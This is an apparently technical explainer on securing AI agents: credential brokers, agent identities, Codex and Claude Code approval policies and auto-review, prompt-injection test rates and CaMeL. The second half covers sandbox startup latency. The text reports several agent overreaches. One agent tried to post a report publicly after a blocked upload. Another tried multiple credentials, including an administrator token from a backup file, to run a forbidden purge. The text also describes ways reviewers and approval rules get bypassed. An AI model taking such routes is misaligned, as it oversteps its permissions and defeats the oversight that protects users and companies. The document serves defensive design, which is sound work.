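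Nono's stand-ins last for one tool call, while Claude Code's cloud version lets users store "network secrets" that last until someone deletes them. Anthropic says such a secret applies to every session in its cloud environment, no matter who started the session. Storing a secret also lets those sessions reach its destinations, even if the network setting would otherwise block them. An administrator who adds a key for one task may therefore give every later task in that environment both the key's authority and access to destinations that were previously blocked.

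A credential can also be made to work only from one particular sandbox, so that a stolen copy is useless on the thief's own computer. Runloop, which provides sandboxes for agents, issues tokens of this kind.

### Revoking the agent's token and the user's

If an agent uses its user's token, the company can't revoke the agent's access without also disconnecting the user and any other program that uses the token. Overslash's *Identities* describes a system that gives the user, the agent and any helper agent separate credentials, so that an administrator can revoke one without affecting the others.

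Cancelling the agent's stand-in is enough only if the real secret stayed hidden. If the secret leaked through a flaw in the broker or was logged by mistake, a thief can use it without the broker, and the company has to replace it at the service that issued it. With a broker, the company has only one copy to update. E2B, another sandbox provider, looks up the secret's current value for every request, so a new key takes effect immediately. Nono's proxy loads credentials when it starts (in *credential.rs*), so a new key may not take effect until the proxy restarts.

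When an employee leaves, cancelling her tokens stops an agent that acts with them, but an agent with its own account can keep running the tasks she scheduled. Somebody has to find those tasks and decide whether they should continue.

### The agent's own identity or the user's

Developers haven't settled whether an agent should log in to other services as the user or with its own account. Anthropic does both in Claude Tag, its agent for the workplace chat service Slack. In a one-to-one message, the agent mostly uses the sender's accounts. In a shared channel, it normally has its own account in each service, which an administrator sets up.

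Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that having an agent act as the user doesn't work well in channels, because several people may direct the same task and no one person's permissions are always the right ones. Scheduled work may also run long after the requester has logged off. Giving the agent its own accounts also keeps employees' private documents out of shared conversations, and other services' logs show which actions were the agent's. Revoking the agent's identity ends its access everywhere it used that identity. The paper adds that the agent's abilities in a channel are easier to predict because they don't depend on who asks.

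That same rule lets people reach things through the agent that they can't reach themselves. A channel member with no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings permit. By default, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can use Claude in channels, according to Anthropic's *Security and data*. Anthropic suggests that administrators limit each channel's access to suit its least-privileged member. It also says the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start, but a company can't do both in a channel whose members have different levels of access.

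An agent that acts as the user can't exceed her permissions, but it may inherit far more of them than its task needs. Its actions also appear under her name. For example, Claude Code on the web can reply to review comments from the user's GitHub account, though Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* says each reply is labeled as coming from Claude Code.

A company can also require both sets of permissions. Mistral AI's coding agent changes GitHub projects with a user's token. *GitHub repositories and permissions*, from Mistral AI, explains that the user's permissions and the app's both apply, so the agent can do only what both allow. Anthropic plans a similar check for Claude Tag, along with one-time approvals for sensitive actions. Requiring both seems safer when one person directs the agent. It helps less with a scheduled task or a shared conversation, because somebody still has to decide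 whose permissions count. Anthropic's argument for separate accounts is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about these situations and doesn't compare how often each arrangement fails.

### What the code can do with a secret it can't read

dvergr calls the risk that remains "use-not-read". The code can't read the key, but it can still use it with the service the key belongs to. BoxLite's *Secrets and security*, the documentation for another sandbox system, similarly calls its placeholder "a dummy value, not an authorization boundary". If an attacker's instructions control the code, the broker will add the real key to any harmful request that its rules permit. Hiding the key does keep the attacker from taking it away and using it elsewhere, which makes the damage easier to stop.

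For the sales agent, the company's tracker server acts as the broker. It holds the tracker token and submits the post. If the company had given the server a token from the analyst's account with access to the whole tracker, neither the Python code nor the model could have read it, but a bug in the server could have let a request edit or delete posts in any project, and the tracker would have accepted it.

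The agent has a separate tracker account that can only create posts in the Regional Sales project. The tracker rejects any other request from this account, even if the server has a bug. If the tracker can't restrict an account this tightly, the server's code is the only limit and needs a careful security review.

The separate account also lets the company shut off the agent without locking out the analyst. But an agent with its own account could give its summaries to people who aren't allowed to see the sales data. To prevent this, the harness starts a task only for employees who may open the sales file themselves, and the company gives access to the Regional Sales project only to people who may read the summaries.

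The table compares the misuse that each credential permits if the server's own checks fail.

| Misuse | Token for the whole tracker | Permission to post in one project |
|---|---|---|
| Reading confidential posts | In any project the analyst can open | Blocked |
| Editing, closing or deleting colleagues' posts | In any project where she can do so | Blocked |
| Publishing customers' names or prices | In any project where she can post | In Regional Sales |
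| Posting false totals | In any project where she can post | In Regional Sales |
| Leaving instructions for another agent that reads the tracker | In any project where she can post | In Regional Sales |
| Triggering automatic actions with a new post | In any project where she can post | In Regional Sales |

A small permission can have large effects if using it triggers automatic actions. Anthropic warns that some GitHub projects run deployment tools whenever someone comments, so an agent's reply could change live infrastructure. Before deploying the sales agent, the company should check what a new post in Regional Sales would trigger.

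No restriction on the account can prevent false totals, because the tracker receives accurate and false summaries as the same kind of request. Someone has to check each summary against the sales figures before the harness sends it.

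## Deciding which actions need approval

The company adds an approval step to catch false totals before they reach the tracker. The harness pauses before a tool call and makes the call only if a person or a reviewing program agrees.

A sandbox sets fixed limits on what code can do, and a command needs approval to go beyond them. OpenAI explains that Codex runs routine commands inside its sandbox without asking and requests approval only when a command needs more access. Approving a shell command usually means running it outside the sandbox, so the approval covers everything the command does. For example, a developer who approves a package installation also lets the package's setup script read her keys.

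The sales agent has permission to post to the tracker, but it still needs approval because a wrong post would mislead other people.

### Codex's approval policies

Codex has three sandbox modes. `read-only` lets the agent inspect files, `workspace-write` applies the default limits described earlier, and `danger-full-access` removes the limits. A separate approval policy determines when Codex asks:

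- `on-request`: Codex works inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it.
- `never`: Codex doesn't ask. The sandbox still applies, so a command that needs more access fails.
- `granular`: The user chooses which kinds of request to receive, and Codex rejects the others automatically.

The `never` policy turns off approval prompts, but the sandbox can still limit what the model does. OpenAI pairs it with `read-only` for automated jobs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. Pairing it with `danger-full-access` removes both the prompts and the sandbox limits.

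Codex used to have a fourth policy, `untrusted`, which ran known read-only commands automatically and asked for approval before running any others. Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed it in August 2026, along with the list of known-safe commands. Under `on-request`, a command that changes files in the workspace now runs without a prompt.

Codex also asks for approval before calling any MCP tool whose description marks it as destructive. This check depends on the tool's developer labeling it correctly.

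### One allowed command and one blocked command

Some commands have to leave the sandbox so often that asking each time would be tedious. OpenAI's *Rules* describes how a user or administrator can settle these cases in advance. Each rule matches the first words of a command and assigns one of three decisions: `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. These two rules cover GitHub's command-line program, `gh`:

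```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
)

prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "merge"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Ask a colleague to review and merge the change.",
)
```

The first rule resembles one that OpenAI uses for its own staff. It lets the agent run `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a pull request (a proposed set of changes), outside the sandbox without asking for approval. The second rule blocks `gh pr merge 7888`, which would add those changes to the project. Codex can show the agent the reason for the block.

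If the agent joins the two commands with `&&`, Codex splits them, checks each one and applies the strictest decision, so it blocks the whole line. It splits only simple chains. When a script contains variables, wildcards, loops or redirected output, Codex treats it as one long command that starts with `bash`. Neither rule above would match that command, so the script wouldn't get automatic permission, but it would also avoid the ban. A careless user could then approve it.

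A rule matches an exact prefix, so it can also miss a command whose words come in a different order. A company that must prevent merges should therefore give the agent a GitHub token that can't merge, and use the rule mainly to avoid pointless requests.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Users approved about 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

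Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for whole tasks. Plans may contain more to disagree with, and they are also easier to read than shell commands and come up less often.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The rate may not carry over to ordinary work, because the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated.

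People also find ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, and many of those rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report similar habits among OpenAI staff in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. One employee's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

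Better sandboxing removes many approval prompts, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits no longer need permission. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts after it added a sandbox to Claude Code. The remaining requests are more likely to deserve attention.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This can be a sensible use of attention if they notice when the agent goes off track. It works less well when commands are long, when several agents run at once, or when a single action can do irreversible damage before anyone can interrupt.

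### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews actions in place of most permission prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan. If a downloaded project's settings would turn off all permission checks, Claude Code starts in manual mode instead.

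Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions need review. Claude can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the developer can inspect and undo those changes through version control. Shell commands, web requests, MCP tools and changes to files outside the project go to the reviewer unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would exempt the commands that could do the most damage.

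The review has two stages:

1. The model gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. In Anthropic's tests this stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones.
2. If the first stage blocks an action, the model reconsiders it with written reasoning. This reduced wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the share of missed overeager actions to 17%.

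The reviewer reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' results. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer, and an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't reach it directly. A separate program scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads them. However, if the user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job `abc123`, the reviewer can't check whether Claude looked up that ID or guessed it.

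When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is available.

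In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could read "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a pull request, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change worth its side effects.

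### Codex's Auto-review

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewing model handles only requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as requests to run a command outside the sandbox or contact a blocked address. Turning the reviewer on doesn't widen the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

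Codex's reviewer can see tool results, the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the proposed action. Seeing tool results gives it more evidence about where a file name or job number came from, but also exposes it to instructions hidden in those results. Anthropic tried giving its reviewer similar material and found that the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. The two products use different models and instructions, so this doesn't show which design is better for Codex.

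If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in its last 50 reviews. These limits stop an agent from trying variations of a refused action until one is approved.

On artificial test cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a reviewing model to ever provide a firm guarantee. Auto-review also cannot stop a harmful action that stays inside the sandbox.

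### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose Claude Code takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are overeager. This number is an assumption, because Anthropic doesn't publish how often overeager actions occur. Applying auto mode's reported error rates gives these averages:

| Type of action | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 overeager actions | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 9,990 benign actions | 40 | 9,950 |

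Auto mode blocks about 48 actions, but only about eight of those blocks stop a real problem. The unnecessary blocks are tolerable because Claude usually finds another way to continue the task. The 1.7 problems that auto mode misses matter more, because eight successful blocks don't make up for a miss that deletes a database.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, about nine of which were missed. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 0.4% figure is more precise because Anthropic measured it on 10,000 real tool calls, though all of them came from its own employees.

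The miss rate also depends heavily on the kind of action. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, which were meant to be obviously dangerous. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises an independent test with much harder cases, in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) and blocked about 20% of the permitted ones. At that miss rate, eight of the ten overeager actions in the example would get through. Ordinary work presumably contains fewer such cases, but a vague request in a folder full of similar names is close to one.

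Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. Together with the tester experiment, the comparison is still fair evidence that auto mode is safer than approving actions out of habit, but Anthropic recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

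### Current prompt-injection rates

The figures given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7 were about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain the increase, because if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of the 100 attempts would succeed about 9.5% of the time.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran a newer comparison in July 2026. It hid 72 attacks in material an agent would read, such as web pages, and ran each one ten times against each model. The attacks aimed to cause irreversible harm, such as fraud or data theft.

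| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the test is a poor measure of the protection auto mode adds. Auto-review had a clearer effect, stopping about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

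The comparison between the companies needs more caution because Anthropic paid for the test, OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and the testers used their own browser tools instead of either company's. The ten runs also repeated the same attack, while a determined attacker would change it after each failure, so a rate of zero in this test can't replace the figure for 100 adaptive attempts.

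### When the user supplies the attack

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Approval prompts would probably not have stopped it, because the employee had just asked Claude to do the task and believed it was routine. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

A reviewing model that checks whether an action matches the user's wishes has the same difficulty. *Ajar* (2026), a study of the actions that agent defences leave open, found evidence of this in auto mode. The experimenters normally told Claude in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, to propose a call for auto mode to judge. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call.

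Anthropic has since added hard denies, which are categories of action that auto mode should refuse even if the user asks. One covers sending secrets or private code to outside services. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Hard denies protect a deceived user better because her consent no longer matters, but the reviewing model still has to recognise the action as a leak. Egress control would block the transfer without depending on that judgement. Anthropic gives no results for the phishing prompt with hard denies in place.

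### Rules about a sequence of actions

Ordinary software can enforce some rules without judging anyone's intentions or relying on an agent to comply. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written instructions with a program that blocked forbidden requests. Under neutral instructions and without the program, coding agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The study's analysis was inconclusive because the numbers were too small. In one run, the program refused seven requests from an agent to use an administrative purge command, and the agent reported that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

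Rules that check each action separately can't catch every leak. Reading customer data and contacting a website may each be harmless, but a program that reads the data and then contacts a website could be sending the data out. Strands Box, the AWS sandbox, can apply rules to such sequences.

It passes the agent's actions through four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, MCP tools and network traffic. All four record actions in a shared history and use the same policy engine to decide whether to allow the next action. The engine blocks anything that no rule permits. According to Help Net Security, a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder, whether it read the file with a shell command or Python. Other rules can allow the agent to upload code only after the tests pass, or cap its payments at $100 a day.

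AWS demonstrates a limit of three Slack posts in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can wait instead of looking for a workaround. These rules apply the same way every time, and a persuasive prompt can't change them.

However, the history omits any access to files that the user lets the agent open directly, because the operating system controls that access and the policy engine doesn't record it. A rule about customer data would have no effect on those files. For the rule to work, the user has to leave files containing customer data off the direct-access list so that the agent reads them through a checkpoint.

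This richer policy layer also adds code that has to be trusted, so Marc Brooker of AWS warned that bugs could make it possible to bypass it. A basic process sandbox relies mainly on the kernel, while Strands Box also relies on its interpreters and on software that intercepts network traffic. AWS wrote that code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively. Brooker also acknowledged that the policies can be hard to read and write, so a company might enforce a rule that doesn't do what its author intended.

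### Following the data with CaMeL

A sequence rule can block more than it needs to. If an agent has read customer data and then needs to fetch exchange rates, the rule blocks the request even though it contains no customer data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data goes.

CaMeL uses two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside data, and it writes a program for the whole task. A special interpreter runs that program. When the program needs to extract something from outside text, such as a delivery date from an email, it passes the text to a second model that can't call tools. An instruction hidden in the email can make the second model return a wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program.

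A wrong value can still do harm, for example if it is used as the recipient's address for a confidential document. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and carries those labels through later calculations. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy. It can block sending the document to an address that came from a stranger's email but allow one the user typed.

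On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with what its developers call provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. The paper's first version reported only 67% for CaMeL. Some tasks are difficult because the first model has to plan before it sees the data. Models writing whole programs had similar trouble when they didn't know a tool's output fields.

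The guarantee covers the program's steps and the data flows that the policy restricts, but not whether the text is true. An injected instruction could still make the second model summarise an email falsely, and rules about data flow wouldn't prevent that. Somebody also has to write the policies, and approval fatigue returns if those policies send too many uncertain cases to the user.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in their reply *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that the design trusts the user's prompt. This matters in the phishing exercise, where a pasted prompt would shape the program itself. They propose screening the prompt first, but that would add another judgement that could be wrong. A strict policy against sending credentials outside the company could still block the theft, because CaMeL checks policies no matter who asked for the program.

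CaMeL would not suit the sales agent well. The regional totals come from the same records as the customers' names and prices, so the interpreter would label the totals as customer data too. A strict policy would block every useful summary. To permit the totals but not the names, the company would have to define which calculations make the data safe to publish.

### Sorting the sales agent's actions

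The sales agent makes at most one post per task, and the analyst can judge a post more easily than Python code, so the company asks her to approve only the post.

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run Python on the copied sales file | Allowed | The container limits the damage, and she can't usefully review the code |
| Write to the scratch folder | Allowed | The harness deletes the folder after the task |
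| Create the post | Reviewed by the analyst | Colleagues will rely on the totals |
| Retry an approved post that got no reply | Allowed | The text and identifier are the same, so the retry can't create a duplicate |
| Create a post containing a customer's name | Refused | The summary doesn't need names |
| Create a second post | Refused | One task needs only one |
| Open other files or connect to the network | Refused | The task doesn't need them |

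Before the analyst sees the draft, the harness checks it for customer names from the sales file. This check will miss a misspelled name or a description that identifies a customer, so she still has to read the draft. But it works even if she pasted in a harmful prompt herself, because it doesn't depend on what she wants.

She then sees the exact title and body next to regional totals that the harness calculated with a short program the company wrote. Using the model's own totals would let the same mistake appear on both sides of the comparison. If the figures agree and the text is suitable, she approves it.

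The approval applies only to the text she saw. The harness stores that text and sends it to the tracker server without returning it to the model. If the model proposes a new version, she has to approve that version separately. The harness holds the draft until she answers.

The refused actions have no "allow anyway" button. If the analysis later needs exchange rates or another file, an administrator can change the policy before a task starts, when nobody is waiting for the agent to finish.

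## Reducing the delay that isolation adds

The sales agent gets a new gVisor container for every task and a new Python process for every call. This keeps one run's data and mistakes from affecting the next, but the analyst has to wait while the container and Python start. Other agents run code dozens of times in a task and may wait each time. Developers can shorten the wait by preparing sandboxes in advance or by reusing them, though some kinds of reuse weaken the isolation.

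### Where the time goes

The wait for a tool call can have five parts:

- fetching the image, if the server doesn't already have a copy
- starting the sandbox
- importing libraries, which means loading their code into Python and running it
- running the model's script
- saving the sandbox's state, if the agent may need to return to it

In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the first three parts of the delay for an image containing the libraries pandas (data), PyTorch (machine learning) and NLTK (language processing). The server had no copy of the image and fetched it over a 1 Gbit/s connection, and the sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and extracting the part of the image with the three libraries took 15.0 seconds, and starting the container and importing the libraries took 2.1 seconds. A server that already has the image therefore avoids most of the wait.

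Imports can still be slow when the image is on the server's disk. In a second test, importing one of the three libraries took between 2.7 and 7.3 seconds. Python spent more than half of that time compiling the library's source code into bytecode, the form it runs. When the library was compiled in advance, the import took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. The imports in the first test were faster, probably because the server still had the newly extracted files in memory.

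*SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the sandboxes for 32 tools, including a web browser and a database, took to start. Most took two to four seconds, but the heaviest took nearly 20.

The harness can't avoid these delays by using the agent's first script to prepare everything the task will need, because the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one and its needs change along the way. Sivaraman and colleagues found that 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions they examined imported new packages after the first turn.

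### Starting the sandbox at a better time

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that originally created a container at the start of every session. The user waited while the container started and copied the project, even if the agent never ran any code. Anthropic changed the service to create a container only when a tool call needs one. The median time before the model's first word fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, the time that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. A session that runs code still has to wait for its container, but later in the task.

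A warm pool removes that later wait by keeping some sandboxes running before anyone needs them. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox* describes a service that assigns one as soon as a request arrives, instead of fetching an image and starting from scratch. Google Cloud says the pool can assign 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster of servers, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds.

The waiting sandboxes take up memory and processor time that other programs could use. To free these resources, Google can save an idle sandbox as a snapshot, shut it down, and resume it later. Resuming takes seconds, so it is slower than using a sandbox that is already running. These snapshots require gVisor and don't work with microVMs, according to Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots*.

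A pool is also less practical when agents use many different tools, because each tool may need its own kind of sandbox. SpecBox tries to predict which sandbox the agent will need and starts it while the model is still writing. One program searches the model's text for words associated with each tool, and another compares the text's meaning with each tool's purpose. SpecBox starts a sandbox as soon as either program finds a likely match.

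The keyword program works best when it waits for two matching words. With one, the average delay was 787 milliseconds, because common words such as "search" appear in the descriptions of many tools and trigger the wrong sandboxes. The delay fell to 323 milliseconds with two words and rose to 622 with three, probably because the third word often arrived too late.

SpecBox also uses earlier sessions to predict which tool an agent will need next. If agents usually read a document after searching for papers, SpecBox can start the document reader's sandbox during the search. It does this only for sandboxes that are slow to start and have at least a 60% chance of being needed next, and it prepares at most one per step.

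In a test with 20 requests a second, the 99th-percentile time for a whole session was 88.7 seconds with SpecBox and 257.2 seconds when each sandbox started on demand. Part of that gain may come from SpecBox's reuse of earlier results. SpecBox's peak memory was 49.4 GiB, which was 22% more than the 40.4 GiB used when starting sandboxes on demand and 39% less than the 80.6 GiB used when keeping every sandbox running.

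A wrong prediction only wastes some memory, as long as the sandbox does nothing until the model makes the call. SpecBox follows this rule and discards unused sandboxes.

### Keeping software and sessions ready

A server can keep an image or a prepared container on its disk so that later tasks don't have to download or install the same software. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that caching containers cut the median completion time of Codex's cloud tasks by 90%. OpenAI doesn't give the completion times or say how much of each task was setup.

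One large image with all the common packages can serve many kinds of tasks. Online notebook services such as Google Colab work this way. The server stores the image once and scripts don't have to wait for a download, but every new Python process still has to import the packages it uses.

Keeping a session open avoids repeating the imports. Readie can keep a container running for a set time so that libraries and variables stay in memory for later calls in the same session. But an open session also preserves the effects of earlier mistakes, and it uses memory even while waiting for the model or the user.

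A memory snapshot can give each run a fresh process without repeating the imports. The backend starts Python, imports the libraries and saves the contents of memory. Each new sandbox then starts from a copy of that memory. In Sivaraman and colleagues' test, restoring a snapshot with one of the three libraries took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

Readie uses a small set of shared snapshots and imports whatever packages a script needs that are missing. A company could instead make a separate snapshot for every combination of packages its scripts use, so that each script finds exactly what it needs, but these would take up a lot of space. Sivaraman and colleagues needed 1,308 of them, totalling 279 GB, to cover their test scripts.

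### How large a snapshot should be

A large snapshot leaves fewer packages to import but takes longer to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 snapshots of different sizes and found that the time rose roughly in a straight line. Adding the time for missing packages gives this model:

```text
start time = base + a × snapshot size + import time of missing packages

base = 0.32 seconds
a    = 0.0031 seconds per megabyte
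```

Creating even a nearly empty sandbox takes about 0.32 seconds. A 32 MB snapshot adds about 0.10 seconds, so a script that needs nothing else starts in about 0.42 seconds. A 300 MB snapshot adds 0.93 seconds, for a total of about 1.25 seconds.

Suppose a script needs one package that the small snapshot lacks and that takes 0.7 seconds to import. Starting from the small snapshot takes 0.42 + 0.7 = 1.12 seconds. That is still faster than starting from the 300 MB snapshot, even if that one contains everything the script needs.

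The model also shows when to add a package to a snapshot. Call the package's size *m*, its import time *t*, and the share of the snapshot's scripts that use it *p*. Adding the package makes every script wait *a* × *m* seconds longer, whether the script uses the package or not. It saves *t* seconds for the scripts that do use it, or *p* × *t* per script on average. Adding it therefore reduces the average start time when:

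```text
p × t > a × m
```

A 50 MB package that takes 0.7 seconds to import adds 0.0031 × 50 = 0.155 seconds to each restore. Since 0.155 / 0.7 is about 0.22, including the package in the snapshot saves time overall if more than about 22% of the scripts use it. For 100 scripts, the package adds 15.5 seconds of restore time in total and saves 0.7 seconds per use, so at least 23 scripts have to use it.

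By this calculation, several snapshots can work better than one. A language-processing package that only 10% of scripts use wouldn't be worth adding to a single shared snapshot. But if those scripts have their own snapshot, nearly every script that starts from it uses the package. The other 90% start from a smaller snapshot and don't wait for a package they never use.

This simplified model assumes that packages' sizes and import times add up if each shared dependency is counted only once, and that any missing package is already on disk. A script that has to download a package will take longer than the model predicts.

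### Choosing the set of snapshots

Readie has to choose a set of snapshots that fits within a storage limit. The number of possible sets is far too large to check them all, so it uses a greedy method, which makes the best available choice at each step:

1. Treat every distinct combination of packages in a collection of past scripts, including the packages' dependencies, as a possible snapshot.
2. For each one that fits in the remaining storage, calculate how much it would reduce the total start time if every script used its fastest available snapshot.
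3. Add the one with the largest reduction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing else fits or helps.

The calculation has to be repeated because each choice changes the value of the others. Once the set has a snapshot with pandas and the machine-learning library scikit-learn, another with almost the same packages saves very little time. Sivaraman and colleagues tested a simpler method that ranks the possible snapshots once and works down the list. It kept choosing overlapping snapshots and left 2.2 times as much total delay.

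A greedy method can miss the best set because an early choice may use up storage that a better combination needs. A slower method that tries swapping snapshots in and out improved on the greedy result by at most 7%. The exact solver didn't finish within an hour even on 100 scripts, so it's unknown how far either result is from the best possible.

When a new script arrives, Readie reads its import statements and picks the snapshot with the lowest estimated start time. This isn't always the one with the most matching packages. If a script imports the charting library Matplotlib, a small snapshot without Matplotlib can start faster than a large one that has it but also has PyTorch, which the script doesn't use.

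### Readie's results and their limits

Sivaraman and colleagues planned the snapshots using 15,299 scripts and tested them on 1,535 others. Each method had 15 GB of storage, and Readie used 10 GB for 33 snapshots and 5 GB for packages on disk. Initialization in the table covers everything until a script's libraries are ready, and the averages are the totals divided by the number of scripts.

| Method | Total initialization | Average per script | Total including running the code |
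|---|---|---|---|
| Readie's shared snapshots | 0.33 hours | 0.8 seconds | 2.96 hours |
| A snapshot for each combination of packages | 0.98 hours | 2.3 seconds | 3.88 hours |
| One large shared image | 2.07 hours | 4.9 seconds | 4.73 hours |
| No snapshots, with packages installed each time | 7.31 hours | 17.1 seconds | 9.85 hours |

Separate snapshots did worse than shared ones mainly because most of them didn't fit in the available storage, so the server had to fetch them from elsewhere. When the server could store all 279 GB, separate snapshots took 0.23 hours. Readie took 0.22 hours with a limit of 20 GB, so its advantage comes from needing much less storage, not from restoring each snapshot faster.

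Sivaraman and colleagues also recorded an agent working on 1,084 data-analysis tasks from three benchmarks, and ran the same code in Readie and in each benchmark's own sandbox. Initialization time fell from 1.23 hours to 0.14, which they report as a 9.1-fold speedup. But total time fell only from 4.40 hours to 3.35, a 1.3-fold speedup.

The total improved less because most of it was the time the scripts took to run, which Readie can't shorten. Even if initialization had taken no time, the total would still have been about 3.17 hours, only 1.4 times faster. On InfiAgent, a benchmark with short scripts, the total was 13 times faster. These totals leave out the time the model took to write the code, so a user waiting for the whole task would notice a smaller improvement.

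Readie starts unfamiliar code more slowly. On 832 scripts from a different source, its average start time rose from 0.77 to 1.86 seconds. The 95th percentile rose from 1.57 to 7.07 seconds because some scripts needed packages that their snapshot didn't have. Readie was still faster than the other methods, but a company whose scripts differ from the ones used for planning can expect some slow starts.

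### Returning to an earlier state

Some agents try several solutions to the same problem. For example, a coding agent might edit a file, find that the tests fail, and go back to try a different edit. The harness can easily remove the failed attempt from the conversation. It is harder to undo the attempt in the sandbox, where it may have deleted files, installed packages or changed the memory of a running program.

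The sandbox has to restore files and memory together. If it restores only the files, a program that is still running may rely on contents that are no longer on disk. A simple solution is to restore the original files, restart the agent's program and repeat every command up to the chosen point. In tests reported in *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), this took an average of 14.2 seconds.

Saving a snapshot of the whole virtual machine avoids repeating the commands, but pausing, saving and resuming the machine takes time even when little has changed. Dong and colleagues found that an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It makes a checkpoint, a saved state that the agent can return to, as follows:

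1. It waits until the agent has finished an action, so that no file is half-written.
2. It freezes the layer that holds the latest file changes and puts an empty layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer, so the frozen one stays as it was.
3. It makes a paused copy of the running program. The copy shares the original's memory, and Linux duplicates a piece of memory only when one of them changes it.
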